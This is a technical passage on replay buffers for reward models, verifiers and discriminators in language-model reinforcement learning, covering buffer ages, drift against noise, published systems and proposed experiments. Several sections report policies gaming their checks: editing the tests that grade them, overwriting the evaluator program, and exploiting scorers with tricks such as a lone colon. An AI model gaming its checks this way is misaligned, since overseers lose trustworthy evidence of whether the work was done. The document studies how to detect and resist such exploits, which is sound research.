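Keeping everything produces the same spread of ages as a reservoir but needs more memory. The extra memory rarely matters for ordinary text, since half a million answers of 1,000 tokens each, at 4 bytes a token, take up 2 gigabytes. With a small reservoir, the scorer may also start to memorise the examples, because the trainer draws each one more often than it would from a complete archive. If the trainer draws 250 examples a step from a reservoir of 1,000, each one comes up about once every four steps.

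### How old the examples are

If $B$ entries arrive at each step, a sliding buffer with $N$ places spans $W = N/B$ steps, and its entries have a mean age of about $W/2$. After $T$ steps, the entries in a reservoir have a mean age of about $T/2$. For a mixture that takes a share $\lambda$ of its draws from the sliding buffer,

$$\text{mean age} \approx \lambda\,\frac{W}{2} + (1-\lambda)\,\frac{T}{2}, \qquad \text{share from the last } W \text{ steps} \approx \lambda + (1-\lambda)\,\frac{W}{T}$$

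At step 200, an even mixture with a 20-step span has a mean age of 5 + 50 = 55 steps and draws 50% + 5% = 55% of its examples from the last 20 steps. The table compares the designs at two points in a run.

| Design | Mean age at step 200 | Drawn from the last 20 steps | Mean age at step 1,000 | Drawn from the last 20 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Previous 20-step phase only | 10 to 30 | 100% to 0% | 10 to 30 | 100% to 0% |
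| Sliding buffer, 20 steps | 10 | 100% | 10 | 100% |
| Reservoir, or keep everything | 100 | 10% | 500 | 2% |
| Even mixture | 55 | 55% | 255 | 51% |

The first row has ranges because the trainer refits the scorer only at the end of each phase. The scorer's examples are 10 steps old on average at that point, and they age by another 20 steps before the next refit.

Very few examples in a mixture are close to its mean age, because the trainer draws far more examples from each recent step than from each older one. At step 200, it draws 11 times as many from a typical recent step as from a typical older one, and at step 1,000 it draws 51 times as many. The number drawn from each older step falls as the run goes on.

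The designs also differ in how often the trainer uses each example over a whole run. Suppose it draws $M$ examples a step. In a sliding buffer, an entry stays for $N/B$ steps with a chance of about $M/N$ of being drawn at each one, so it gets $M/B$ draws on average, however long the buffer is. A longer buffer doesn't make the trainer repeat examples less often, but spreads the repeats over more steps. If the trainer keeps everything, an entry from step $t$ competes with $Bs$ entries at each later step $s$, and by step $T$ it has had about

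$$\sum_{s=t}^{T}\frac{M}{B\,s} \;\approx\; \frac{M}{B}\,\ln\frac{T}{t}$$

draws. With $M = B$ in a run of 1,000 steps, an answer from step 10 gets 4.6 draws on average and one from step 900 gets 0.1. Answers in a reservoir get the same number on average, although most get none and the survivors get many. Either design therefore spends much of the scorer's training on the policy's earliest outputs, whose errors are often the easiest to spot.

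These ages describe only the examples currently in the buffer. Unless the scorer is retrained from scratch, it may also retain something from examples that left the buffer long ago. How much it retains depends on how quickly new training overwrites old.

### Counting entries or counting steps

The arithmetic above assumes that the same number of entries arrives at every step. In practice, trainers often store only some of the responses, so the number of steps a sliding buffer spans can change even though its size is fixed. For example, a buffer with 1,280 places spans 10 steps if the trainer stores all 128 candidates from each step, but 20 steps if it stores half of them.

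| Share of candidates that are correct | Span if only correct answers enter | Span if only wrong answers enter |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 40 steps | 13 steps |
| 50% | 20 steps | 20 steps |
| 75% | 13 steps | 40 steps |
| 95% | 11 steps | 200 steps |

As the policy improves, it makes fewer mistakes, so a buffer of wrong answers gets older while a buffer of correct answers gets fresher. The wrong answers are the bigger concern for a verifier because, once the policy is right 95% of the time, the verifier learns to recognize mistakes from answers up to 200 steps old, many of them from an earlier policy that made cruder mistakes.

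A reservoir has a milder version of the same problem because it samples evenly across entries, not across steps. If the share of correct answers rises steadily from 25% to 75% over 200 steps, a reservoir of correct answers has a mean age of 83 steps and a reservoir of wrong answers has a mean age of 117. Sampling evenly across steps would give a mean age of 100 for both.

A team can keep a sliding buffer's span from drifting by deleting entries according to their step number, but the number of entries then changes with the pass rate. Twenty steps supply 640 correct answers at a 25% pass rate and 1,920 at 75%. As the pass rate rises, wrong answers become scarcer and the policy's mistakes become harder to detect, so a fixed span may leave the verifier with too few wrong answers. Keeping both the span and the number of entries constant requires the trainer to generate extra responses.

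### Why a discriminator needs old examples

The case for keeping history is strongest for discriminators. If each training batch contains equal numbers of expert and policy responses, the best possible discriminator gives a response $y$ the probability

$$D^{*}(y) \;=\; \frac{\rho(y)}{\rho(y)+\bar{\pi}(y)}$$

of being an expert's. Here $\rho(y)$ is how often experts write it, and $\bar{\pi}(y)$ is how often the policies whose responses fill the batch wrote it, averaged over the batch.

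Suppose experts use a stock phrase in 1% of their answers. The policy overused the phrase earlier in training, the discriminator learned to penalise it, and the policy now uses it in only 0.1% of responses. A discriminator trained on only the newest policy responses would rate the phrase 1/(1 + 0.1) = 91% likely to be an expert's. That high reward would push the policy to overuse the phrase again, and the discriminator would have to relearn the penalty. If half the policy responses instead come from the whole history, in which the phrase appears 10% of the time, its average frequency is about 5%. The discriminator's output is then 1/(1 + 5) = 17%, which is too low to push the policy back to the phrase.

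Old entries provide this protection, but they can also distort the reward. If the policy has only recently learned to write a response as often as experts do, say 2% of the time, the correct output is 50%. If half the draws come from a history in which the response appears 0.2% of the time, the output is 65%, which rewards the policy for writing it more often than experts do. Old entries are less of a problem for a verifier of finished answers, because whether an answer is correct doesn't depend on who wrote it. They cause more trouble for a scorer trained on value labels, which change with the policy.

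Cai and colleagues provide the most direct evidence that cycling happens with language models. Their method, RARO, keeps every answer the policy has produced. Half of the discriminator's training pairs come from this archive and half from the current batch, so their mean age after $T$ steps is about $T/4$, or 75 steps at step 300. When they removed the archive and trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on maths problems, the discriminator's reward began to swing widely after about 300 steps. They concluded that the policy was rotating through tricks, each of which worked after the discriminator had forgotten it. Eventually the discriminator rated every pair a tie, and the policy stopped learning.

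The final policy solved 41.3% of the 635 test problems with the archive and 35.4% without it, a difference of about 37 problems. Ordinary fine-tuning on expert answers solved 35.7%. Cai and colleagues report margins of error of 1.9 and 1.8 points, which account for the choice of test problems but not for differences between training runs. They pick each method's best checkpoint on separate validation problems, so the 35.4% may well come from a checkpoint saved before the collapse.

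This experiment isolates the effect of having a buffer, but it can't show that the discriminator needed the whole history. A buffer of the last 50 steps might have broken the cycle just as well. The buffer also didn't always stabilize training. When Cai and colleagues used the full method to train a 7-billion-parameter model to write poetry, the policy and discriminator rewards still oscillated, although the poems improved overall.

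### An even mixture of a sliding buffer and a reservoir

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2026), in *Right in the Right Way*, fill the recent half from a sliding buffer, not just the current batch, and the older half from a reservoir. Their method, VARL, is for tasks where a check exists but captures only part of what people want. For example, a policy that fixes bugs can pass the unit tests by rewriting the whole program. VARL multiplies the result of the check, 0 or 1, by a discriminator's estimated probability that a human wrote the answer, so the policy earns a high reward only for a fix that passes the tests and looks like a person's.

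Only answers that pass the check enter the two buffers. A failing answer gets no reward regardless of the discriminator's output, so training on it would waste effort on the easy task of distinguishing broken programs from human-written ones. Damani and colleagues chose the mixture to counter cycling and forgetting, which Cai and colleagues also describe.

At each step, the policy answers 128 prompts eight times each, and the trainer randomly picks one answer per prompt as a candidate for the discriminator. The discriminator trains on batches of 1,024 examples, half of them human. If the other 512 come equally from the two buffers and half of the candidates pass, then at each step 64 new answers enter the sliding buffer and the trainer draws 256 from it, so each answer is drawn about four times before it leaves.

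Because the buffers accept only passing answers, a fixed-size sliding buffer covers fewer steps as the policy improves. On an arithmetic task, accuracy rose from 20% to 60%. If the pass rate rose by as much, the buffer's span fell by two thirds. A trainer could limit this decline by discarding the failing answers before picking one answer for each prompt. With a 25% chance of success on each attempt, 90% of groups of eight contain at least one passing answer, so about 115 answers would enter the buffer at each step, compared with nearly 128 at a 75% chance, and the span would hardly change. Real prompts vary in difficulty, so the span would change more than this, but it should still be much steadier than if the trainer picked an answer first.

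The runs lasted only about 195 steps, one pass through 25,000 story prompts at 128 per step, so the reservoir's entries had a mean age of almost 100 steps by the end. A reservoir large enough to hold all the passing answers would be the same as keeping everything.

Damani and colleagues report an episode in which the reservoir might have helped. In the arithmetic task, the policy could cheat by editing the tests that graded its answers. Cheating became more common around step 30 but fell to about 1% by the end of training, compared with more than 96% for policies trained without the discriminator. They suggest that the discriminator learned to recognise cheating once it was common. A short sliding buffer would soon have deleted those examples, while the reservoir would have kept some. If the policy cheated in 10% of passing answers for 10 steps, about two of the 256 reservoir draws in each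 batch would still show cheating at the end of the run, around step 117. In a run of 1,000 steps, that would fall to one draw in every four batches.

VARL is a well-described example of the design, but it provides no evidence that the buffers help. The paper's analysis varies the KL penalty, the form in which the discriminator reads an answer, and how the two rewards are combined, but not the buffers, so the effect of those two examples per batch is unknown.

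### Separate buffers for good and bad answers

A discriminator trained to tell expert responses from policy responses may learn differences in style that have nothing to do with quality. Fanconi, Astorga and van der Schaar (2025), in *Learning Reasoning Rewards from Expert Demonstrations with Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, reduce this risk by including both styles in each of two buffers. Policy responses that reach the same final answer as the expert's go into the positive buffer with the expert responses. Those that reach a different answer go into the negative buffer, along with copies of expert responses that the trainer has corrupted, for instance by changing a number or flipping a plus sign.

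In Fanconi and colleagues' method, the trainer keeps the 50 most recent batches and draws a balanced sample from them, which they say prevents data drift. They also want the buffers to give the scorer a broader and more slowly changing set of examples. Their pseudocode never removes entries, so a literal implementation would keep them all. If each policy update adds one batch, the 50-batch limit covers the last 50 of a run's 400 updates, and the stored batches are about 25 updates old on average.

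Measuring buffer size in batches instead of entries fixes the span of training a buffer covers as the policy improves, and drawing equal numbers of positive and negative examples stops the scorer from learning that most answers are good. But the mix of examples in the negative buffer still changes. Suppose each question contributes eight policy responses and one corrupted expert response. The policy's own mistakes make up 80% of the negative examples (4 of 5) when half of its responses disagree with the expert, but only 44% (0.8 of 1.8, on average) when a tenth disagree. The scorer then learns about bad reasoning mostly from artificial errors, which may not resemble the ones the policy still makes.

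Sorting responses by agreement with the expert raised a 3-billion-parameter model's accuracy on grade-school maths to 56%, from 31% when the scorer learned only to separate expert from policy responses. This comparison tests the labels. The other ablations vary the corruptions, the limits on rewards and the number of responses per question, but none of them removes the buffers.

The buffers also did not guarantee stable training. A 7-billion-parameter policy reached 85.8% on the same maths problems when the scorer judged only the end of each response. When the scorer judged every token, the policy reached only 38.4%, well below the 70.1% from ordinary fine-tuning. Fanconi and colleagues attribute the failure to noise in the token-level rewards, which the buffers' broader set of training examples evidently couldn't remove.

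### A long sliding buffer

The buffer with the longest history in absolute terms belongs to a continuous flow model, an unusual kind of language model that generates all the tokens of an answer together. It refines random numbers into a numerical representation of each token over a fixed number of steps, usually 64, and only then converts the result into text. In *Backpropagating Verifier Rewards Through Continuous Flow Language Models*, Han, Hu and Liu (2026) train a critic to predict from a partly refined representation whether the finished answer will pass a rule-based checker. They then update the policy's parameters in the direction that most increases the critic's prediction. The critic therefore serves as a reward model, even though its labels come from a checker.

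In each iteration, the trainer updates the policy once, adds 32 fresh answers to the buffer, and updates the critic twice, using 64 stored examples each time. The buffer holds the newest 16,384 examples, so it spans 512 iterations, and the trainer draws each example about four times before deleting it. The runs last 1,000 or 1,500 iterations. Nothing leaves the buffer during the first 512, so for about half of the shorter runs and a third of the longer ones, it is identical to a buffer that keeps everything. After that, the mean age of the stored examples stays at about 256 iterations.

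Memory is a better reason to limit the buffer's size here than it is with text. On the arithmetic tasks, each stored example is two arrays of 72 × 512 numbers, which take about 0.3 megabytes at 4 bytes a number. The full buffer takes nearly 5 gigabytes.

Han and colleagues acknowledge that, because the examples carry value labels, the critic learns from a mixture of past policies instead of the current one. They accept this to have enough examples for each refit, and they rely on small policy updates to limit the error. They also store each answer at a late point, usually step 40 of 64, when most of the outcome is already settled, so the labels should stay accurate for longer as the policy changes.

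The learning rate falls to a tenth of its starting value during training. In a run of 1,500 iterations, the first 512 account for about 57% of the learning rate summed over all iterations, and the last 512 for about 11%. If the policy changes roughly in proportion to the learning rate, the buffer is most outdated when it first fills up and then becomes more representative of the current policy, although its mean age in iterations stays the same.

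To test the value of refitting, Han and colleagues froze the critic in a run on Game24, a puzzle of combining four numbers to make 24. The policy started at 44.0% accuracy. With a frozen critic, it rose to 49.3% and then collapsed to 0.5%, while the critic's predictions approached certainty. With a refitted critic, it peaked at 58.2% and finished at 57.5%. Examples with a mean age of 256 updates were evidently recent enough to prevent the collapse.

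That is encouraging for teams that want long buffers, but the result may not hold in ordinary reinforcement learning. In this setup the policy follows the critic's gradient directly, so it can find and exploit an error much faster than a policy that only learns the scores of its own samples. In the ordinary setting, a frozen scorer might last longer and the policy might move at a different speed. The comparison also tests refitting as a whole, so we can't tell from it whether a buffer of 50 iterations would have done better than one of 512.

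The table compares the four systems. The mean ages follow from their designs, and the last column gives the experiment that comes closest to testing each system's buffer.

| System | Source of the scorer's examples | Mean age | Closest test of the buffer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cai and colleagues | Half current batch, half all past answers | 75 at step 300 | Training without the archive |
| Damani and colleagues | Half sliding buffer, half reservoir | 49 to 98 at step 195, depending on the sliding buffer's size | None |
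| Fanconi and colleagues | 50 newest batches, sorted by answer | 25 | None |
| Han and colleagues | 16,384 newest examples | 256 | Training without refitting |

The ages can't be used to rank how outdated the examples are, because the learning rates, models and methods differ. Fanconi and colleagues start the policy at a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁶, which is five times the starting rate that Han and colleagues use and ten times the rate in VARL.

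### Testing the scorer on the newest responses

When a buffer holds mostly old examples, a scorer's average training accuracy can stay high even if it does poorly on new ones. For example, if the last 20 steps supply 10% of the training examples, the average can stay above 85% even if the scorer gets half of the responses from those steps wrong. Two of the systems therefore measure performance on the newest responses separately, but they use the measurement for opposite purposes.

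Han and colleagues worry that the critic will fall behind the policy. Every 10 iterations, they compute the critic's AUC on the newest 256 examples, and if it is below 0.9, they train it for eight more steps. Those steps draw 64 examples each from the whole buffer of 16,384, so only about eight of the 512 draws would come from the newest 256 entries. If the critic is failing because the policy has started to do something new, almost all of the extra training examples will be from before the change. Drawing half of each extra batch from the newest 256 entries would supply 32 times as many recent examples without generating any more data.

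Damani and colleagues update the discriminator only when its accuracy on the newest batch is below 80%, to keep it from getting too far ahead of the policy. If it can identify nearly all of the policy's answers, they all receive almost no reward and the policy has little to learn from. A perfect imitation of human answers would hold any discriminator to 50% accuracy, so the rule should skip most updates while the policy's answers are easy to identify and few once they resemble human ones.

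Each step without an update adds to the age of the data the discriminator last learned from. In the earlier example of an even mixture at step 200, the examples have a mean age of 55 steps when the trainer draws them from the buffer. After 30 steps without an update, their mean age is 85. The test on the newest batch limits the risk, because a drop below 80% restarts training. But the test measures only whether the discriminator can tell the policy's answers from human ones. A discriminator could pass by recognising a single habit of style while overrating another flaw that the policy has just begun to exploit.

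## Choosing how much history to keep

A longer buffer gives a scorer more examples and keeps the policy's old mistakes in the training data, but the extra examples come from earlier versions of the policy. The right length depends on how fast the policy changes, how many labels arrive at each step and how likely old mistakes are to come back.

### Drift against noise

A toy model shows the simplest of these trade-offs. Suppose a team tracks a single number, such as the share of the policy's answers that are right, and this number rises by $d$ at every step. The team labels $B$ answers a step and averages the results over the last $L$ steps. The average lags behind the current value by about $dL/2$. It is also noisy, because it comes from only $BL$ answers. If a single answer has variance $s^2$, the average has variance $s^2/(BL)$. The expected squared error is therefore

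$$E(L) \;=\; \left(\frac{dL}{2}\right)^2 + \frac{s^2}{BL}$$

A longer span increases the first term and reduces the second. The derivative, $d^2L/2 - s^2/(BL^2)$, is zero at

$$L^{*} \;=\; \left(\frac{2s^2}{B\,d^2}\right)^{1/3}$$

If about half the answers are right, $s^2$ is 0.25. With 64 labels per step and a drift of 0.001 (0.1 percentage points) per step, the best span is about 20 steps. If the drift doubles, the best span falls to about 12 steps. The table gives the typical errors in percentage points for the slower drift.

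| Span | Error from drift | Error from noise | Total error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 steps | 0.3 | 2.8 | 2.8 |
| 10 steps | 0.5 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 20 steps | 1.0 | 1.4 | 1.7 |
| 40 steps | 2.0 | 1.0 | 2.2 |
| 100 steps | 5.0 | 0.6 | 5.0 |

The total error changes little near the best span, so a team doesn't need to find it exactly. But a span four times too long raises the error by 135%, compared with 64% for one four times too short, so a team that can't measure the drift should probably err toward a shorter span.

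A scorer has to learn much more than one number. Statisticians have studied this harder problem since the early 1990s, with similar results. *Statistical Learning under Nonstationary Mixing Processes* (2015) fits a function to the newest $v^{1/3}\gamma^{-2/3}$ examples, where $\gamma$ limits how much the data can change from one example to the next and $v$ measures the complexity of the functions to choose from. The power of −2/3 for drift is the same as in the toy model, but the span now also grows with $v$. A scorer a thousand times as complex as a single average would have a best span ten times as long, or 200 steps instead of 20. Complexity measures of this kind are of little use for large pretrained networks, so the formula can't be applied directly to a language model.

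Label noise also affects how much drift is tolerable. At the best span, the toy model's error is about $0.87\,(2s^2d/B)^{1/3}$, so halving it requires reducing the drift to an eighth. *Learning with a Drifting Target Concept* (2015) considers labels without noise, for which the tolerable drift is proportional to the square of the error, so halving the error requires reducing the drift only to a quarter. Labels from an answer key are closer to this case, and human preferences are closer to the toy model.

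The relevant drift is the change in the scorer's loss, which can be very different from the change in the text. *New Analysis and Algorithm for Learning with Drifting Distributions* (2012) measures drift by "discrepancy", the largest difference in average loss between two distributions for any of the available functions. If a policy starts every answer with a new greeting, its KL divergence from the old policy is large, but a maths verifier that ignores greetings can still be trained on the old examples.

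A team rarely knows the drift in advance. *An Adaptive Algorithm for Learning with Unknown Distribution Drift* (2023) proves that an algorithm can still choose a window almost as good as the best one. *An Improved Algorithm for Learning Drifting Discrete Distributions* (2024) gives a later version for discrete data, which starts with only the newest example and lengthens the window until a statistical test detects drift. This works because drift too small to detect does little harm. In the toy model, comparing two neighbouring windows would typically reveal the drift once each was about 31 steps long, which isn't far from the best span of 20.

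The speed of drift also changes during a run. If the policy's drift slows to a tenth of its earlier speed, the best span in the toy model grows from 20 steps to 92. A fixed span is therefore likely to be too long early in training or too short later.

### The closest experiment on span

*DyJR* (2026) varied the length of a buffer, but used the buffer to train the policy rather than a scorer. The method stores the policy's recent correct answers and penalises the policy for making them much less probable, so that it doesn't settle on a single way of solving each problem. The trainer draws 512 stored answers at every step, however many the buffer holds.

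| Maximum age of stored answers | Average accuracy on six maths benchmarks |
|---|---|
| No buffer | 29.8% |
| 8 steps | 34.1% |
| 16 steps | 32.9% |
| 32 steps | 31.7% |
| 64 steps | 30.9% |

Accuracy fell each time the age limit doubled. But when the buffer admitted answers only from prompts that the policy had solved in all eight attempts, raising the age limit from 8 to 32 steps increased accuracy from 30.4% to 31.3%. The toy model predicts this pattern, since a longer age limit becomes worthwhile when fewer examples are available.

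Each of the three longer spans was run only once. No run used a limit below 8 steps, so the best span could be even shorter. The result also may not apply to scorers. Old answers in this buffer pull the policy back towards its earlier behaviour, but in a verifier's buffer they still have correct labels.

### Forgetting old tricks

Old outputs can still be useful for training the scorer after the policy stops producing them, although the toy model assumes otherwise. The policy may return to an old trick after the scorer has lost the ability to reject it. A neural network uses the same parameters for many judgements, so training on new outputs can disrupt what it learned from old ones, and the new data does not correct this.

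Researchers met this problem in adversarial image generation, where a generator produces images and a discriminator learns to tell them from real ones. Shrivastava, Pfister and colleagues (2016), in *Learning from Simulated and Unsupervised Images through Adversarial Training*, used this setup to make computer-rendered pictures of eyes look like photographs. To keep the generator from reintroducing flaws that the discriminator no longer detected, they drew half of each batch of generated images from the current generator and half from a buffer of earlier images.

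They tested the buffer by training a second network on the refined pictures to estimate where a person is looking. Its average error on real photographs was 7.8 degrees with the buffer and 12.2 degrees without it. Training on the unrefined pictures gave an error of 11.2 degrees, so refining them without the buffer seems to have been worse than not refining them at all.

A research article from Apple, where the team worked, explains the cycle. A generator can fool the discriminator by producing realistic images or, usually more easily, by producing a new kind of unrealistic image that the discriminator hasn't learned to reject. Training the discriminator on earlier fakes as well makes the easier method less rewarding, because the generator can't keep reusing the same few kinds of fake.

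This method's buffer replaces entries at random, so their ages are distributed differently than in a sliding buffer or a reservoir. Suppose the buffer holds 1,000 entries and the trainer replaces 50 at each step. Each entry then has a 95% chance of surviving a step, and the average age is about 20 steps. Half the entries are gone after 14 steps, but 0.6% survive for 100. The scorer therefore trains mostly on recent outputs, with fewer and fewer from older steps.

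*Unpaired Image-to-Image Translation using Cycle-Consistent Adversarial Networks* (CycleGAN, 2017) adopted the idea to reduce oscillation, using a buffer of only 50 images. Its horse-and-zebra model trained on about 1,000 images of each animal, one at a time, for 200 passes, or roughly 200,000 updates, so the buffer held only a tiny fraction of the history. The paper's ablations vary the loss terms and not the buffer, so it is weak evidence that 50 images are enough, but it does show that a system can succeed with a short history.

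Fake images and wrong answers both keep their labels however old they are, so the comparison with language models holds in this respect. Correctness labels are even safer to store. A discriminator must classify a generated image as fake even if it looks perfect, which teaches it to penalise good images, whereas a verifier can classify an old answer as correct.

A verifier should be less prone to cycling, however. A discriminator is trained to detect any difference between real images and the current fakes, so the features it penalises change with the generator, whereas a verifier's task stays the same. If the verifier is large enough to recognise both old and new errors, it can learn the new ones without forgetting the old. The image experiments therefore apply most directly to discriminators such as the one Cai and colleagues trained, and they probably overstate how much history a verifier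 of finished answers needs. They provide no evidence for storing value labels.

A policy can return to an old exploit even when the scorer hasn't forgotten it. Gupta and Joshi describe a study in which the policy could overwrite the program that evaluated it. Its early attempts failed and it stopped trying, but it later tried again and succeeded, and eventually 99.9% of one model's outputs were cheating. Forgetting can't explain this, because the evaluator never learned from earlier attempts.

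If a team can recognise a trick, it can store examples of it permanently instead of lengthening the whole buffer. Including eight of these examples in every batch of 256 would use about 3% of each batch throughout the run, whereas their share of a reservoir would shrink as the run went on. A general buffer of old outputs is still useful for tricks that nobody noticed.

### When wrong answers become scarce

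As the policy improves, a team that wants equal numbers of right and wrong answers in its training set has to look further back for the wrong ones. Suppose the policy's error rate starts at 50% and halves every 100 steps, and the team labels 128 answers per step. The table shows how far back the team has to look to find 1,000 answers of each kind.

| Step | Error rate | Steps back for 1,000 right answers | Steps back for 1,000 wrong answers |
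|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 25% | 11 | 28 |
| 300 | 6% | 8 | 90 |
| 500 | 1.6% | 8 | 216 |

By step 500, 71% of the wrong answers are more than 100 steps old. They come from a policy that made at least twice as many mistakes as the current one, and many of those mistakes were probably cruder.

The difference in age also gives the verifier a shortcut. Suppose the policy began to use headings at step 400. At step 500, all the right answers in the training set have headings, but only 29% of the wrong ones do. The verifier can reject the other 71% because they have no headings. That rule can't separate right from wrong answers from the current policy, because they all have headings.

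A team can remove this shortcut without extra labelling by drawing the right answers from the same steps as the wrong ones. The right answers will then be older than they need to be, but their labels will still be accurate. The team should also recalibrate the verifier's probabilities on a representative sample, because half of the training answers are wrong, compared with only 1.6% of the new ones.

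Another option is to collect fresh errors from hard prompts. If the policy fails half the time on some of these prompts, 2,000 new attempts at them supply about 1,000 wrong answers. The right answers should then come from the same prompts, or the verifier may learn that answers to hard questions are usually wrong. Verifiers already tend to reject correct answers to hard questions more often. Gupta and Joshi report that one rejected 49.0% of correct answers to the hardest quarter of problems and only 0.6% of those to the easiest quarter.

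### Labelling cost, delay and storage

A short buffer works better when labels are cheap enough to collect in large numbers. In the toy model, collecting eight times as many labels per step halves both the best span and the error. With one label per step, the best span is 79 steps and the error is 6.9 percentage points. With 512 labels per step, they fall to 10 steps and 0.9 points. A team with an answer key can therefore discard examples quickly, while a team that pays people to mark every step of a proof should keep them longer.

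*A Survey of Process Reward Models* (Zheng, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) describes a range of compromises between accurate human labels and cheap automated ones. In one method, ActPRM, people provide a label only when the automated signal is uncertain. This saves money but could be risky in reinforcement learning, because a policy that exploits a scorer produces answers that the scorer rates highly and confidently, so the human labellers may never see the exploit. Some of the labelling budget should therefore go to answers chosen at random.

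Late labels are a problem that no buffer length can solve. If labels arrive $D$ steps late, the error from drift becomes $d(D + L/2)$, and the best span satisfies

$$L^2\,(L + 2D) \;=\; \frac{2s^2}{B\,d^2}$$

If labels arrive 50 steps late and the other numbers stay the same, the best span shrinks from 20 steps to about 8, and the error rises from 1.7 points to 5.8. The best span is shorter because the delay has already made the data old, and a longer buffer adds to their age.

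Storage matters less than either of these, and is a constraint mainly when a trainer keeps many answers to every prompt in fast memory. *DyJR* measured 196 gigabytes of GPU memory for 64 long answers to each of 100,000 prompts, and 0.4 gigabytes for a short buffer of 1,638 answers. A scorer's buffer could sit on an ordinary disk, since the trainer reads only a few hundred entries at a time. Keeping a longer history doesn't slow training, because the computation depends on the number of entries drawn per step.

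### Detecting a stale scorer

A team can check whether its scorer is outdated by labelling a random sample of the current policy's answers and comparing the labels with the scores. The labels must come from a source other than the scorer, and the scorer must not train on the sample before the test. Gupta and Joshi recommend reporting a verifier's error rates on the policy's own outputs at the start and end of training. Repeating the test during the run would also let the team act on the results while training continues.

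Four measurements are useful together: the true negative rate, the AUC (ideally among answers to the same prompt), calibration, and the gap between the average reward and the true share of correct answers. The gap is the easiest to compute but becomes less informative as the policy improves. If 95% of answers are correct, the average reward can exceed that share by at most 5 percentage points, even if the verifier accepts everything.

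A fall in any of these measures could mean that the scorer is outdated or that the remaining errors are harder. To separate the two, a team can save the scorer at several points and test each version on answers from several points, as Nie and colleagues did with their four batches. Suppose a scorer trained up to step 300 rejects 78% of the wrong answers from that step but only 60% of those from step 500, a drop of 18 points. A scorer trained up to step 500 rejects 75% of unseen wrong answers from step 500. The 15 points it recovers measure the effect of old data, and the other 3 probably reflect harder errors. If the newer scorer rejected only 50% of the wrong answers from step 300, it would have lost some of the ability to catch earlier errors.

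Plotting these rates against the age of each scorer's training data shows how long a scorer stays reliable. Age in updates is a rough measure of how much the policy has changed, so a team should also plot the rates against the KL divergence between the policy that generated the training data and the current policy.

The number of labels needed depends on how rare wrong answers are. To have an 80% chance of detecting a change in the true negative rate from $p_1$ to $p_2$, at the usual 5% significance level, each of the two samples needs about

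$$n \;=\; 7.85\;\frac{p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)}{(p_1-p_2)^2}$$

wrong answers. The table converts this into random labels per sample.

| Change in true negative rate | Wrong answers needed | Labels if half the answers are wrong | Labels if 5% are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% to 60% | 80 | 160 | 1,600 |
| 80% to 70% | 290 | 580 | 5,800 |
| 80% to 75% | 1,090 | 2,200 | 22,000 |

If a person takes five minutes to judge an answer, 5,800 labels take more than 480 hours. A small sample takes less time, but it can reveal only a collapse, not a gradual decline, especially late in training.

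Comparing two scorers takes far fewer answers when both are tested on the same ones, because the answers on which they agree cancel out. Suppose 12% of wrong answers are caught only by the newer scorer and 2% only by the older one. About 110 wrong answers are then enough to detect the 10-point difference, compared with 290 for each scorer if they are tested on separate samples.

Automatic checks during training, such as the minimum AUC that Han and colleagues set for their critic, have the same limits. With a minimum of 0.9 and 256 new examples, half of them correct, the AUC has a standard error of about 0.02, so the check would usually detect a fall to 0.85 but could easily miss one to 0.89. The accuracy check that Damani and colleagues use has a similar margin of error.

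Testing for forgetting takes less work than testing for staleness because the labels already exist. A team can save 100 examples of each trick it has found and score them after every refit. It could also include tricks the policy has never tried, such as answering with a single colon, which some language-model judges accept, according to Gupta and Joshi.

### An experiment that would isolate the span

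A decisive experiment would vary only the length of the buffer. The version that needs the least compute uses a single reinforcement learning run. A team saves the policy at regular intervals, samples answers to the same prompts from each saved version and labels them all with the same answer key. It then trains several scorers from scratch on answers from the last 5, 20, 80 or 320 steps, giving each scorer the same number of answers, equal shares of right and wrong answers, and the same number of updates. The team tests every scorer on the same new answers from the final policy. Apart from chance, any differences between the scorers must then come from the ages of their training data.

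This version would show which span produces the most accurate scorer for one particular policy, but not how a policy changes when trained against that scorer. A small blind spot might matter a great deal once training starts to push a policy toward it. The team has to train a separate policy against each span's scorer to measure this effect.

To compare buffers that span different numbers of steps, the team should admit the same number of answers per step to each. If every buffer admits 64 and the trainer draws 256, the trainer uses each answer about four times whatever the span, and all the scorers receive equal numbers of labels, updates and repeats. Giving every buffer the same number of places would change how often the trainer repeats each answer. With 1,280 places and 256 draws a step, a 5-step buffer admits 256 answers a step and uses each about once, while a 320-step buffer admits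 four and uses each about 64 times.

The runs should share their first 320 steps, because the longest buffer isn't full until then. They should continue for at least another 500 steps, since policies in earlier studies often took hundreds of steps to exploit a scorer. The policy must also train without restarts, unlike in Wolf and colleagues' main comparison. The optimiser, value model and KL reference must follow the same schedule in every run, because resetting them along with the reward model made Ackermann and colleagues' results on refitting frequency hard to interpret.

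Two controls would help explain the results. In one, the scorer stays frozen after step 320. In the other, the trainer updates the scorer as often as the other scorers, but on new answers from the policy saved at step 320. If this second control did as well as the scorers trained on data from the current policy, the benefit would come from having a scorer that keeps changing rather than from the current data.

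The team could test forgetting by planting a flaw in the scorer before the runs separate, such as a high reward for a certain phrase. Once the policy has learned to use the phrase, the team would train the scorer on labelled examples to reject it. They would then check whether the policy returns to the phrase hundreds of steps later, and under which spans of history.

Comparing spans takes a lot of compute because results vary by chance between runs. If the standard deviation between random seeds is 2 percentage points, detecting a 3-point difference between two spans takes about seven runs of each. Testing four spans and two controls would then take 42 runs. Each main run in *DyJR* took 32 GPUs about 20 hours, so 42 runs of that size would use about 27,000 GPU-hours.

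Varying the policy's learning rate as well would test the toy model. The model predicts that doubling the drift shortens the best span by only 37%, a change too small to detect in an experiment with spans of 5, 20, 80 and 320 steps. Moving the best span from 80 steps to 20 would take eight times as much drift, and a policy that changes that quickly may not train stably.
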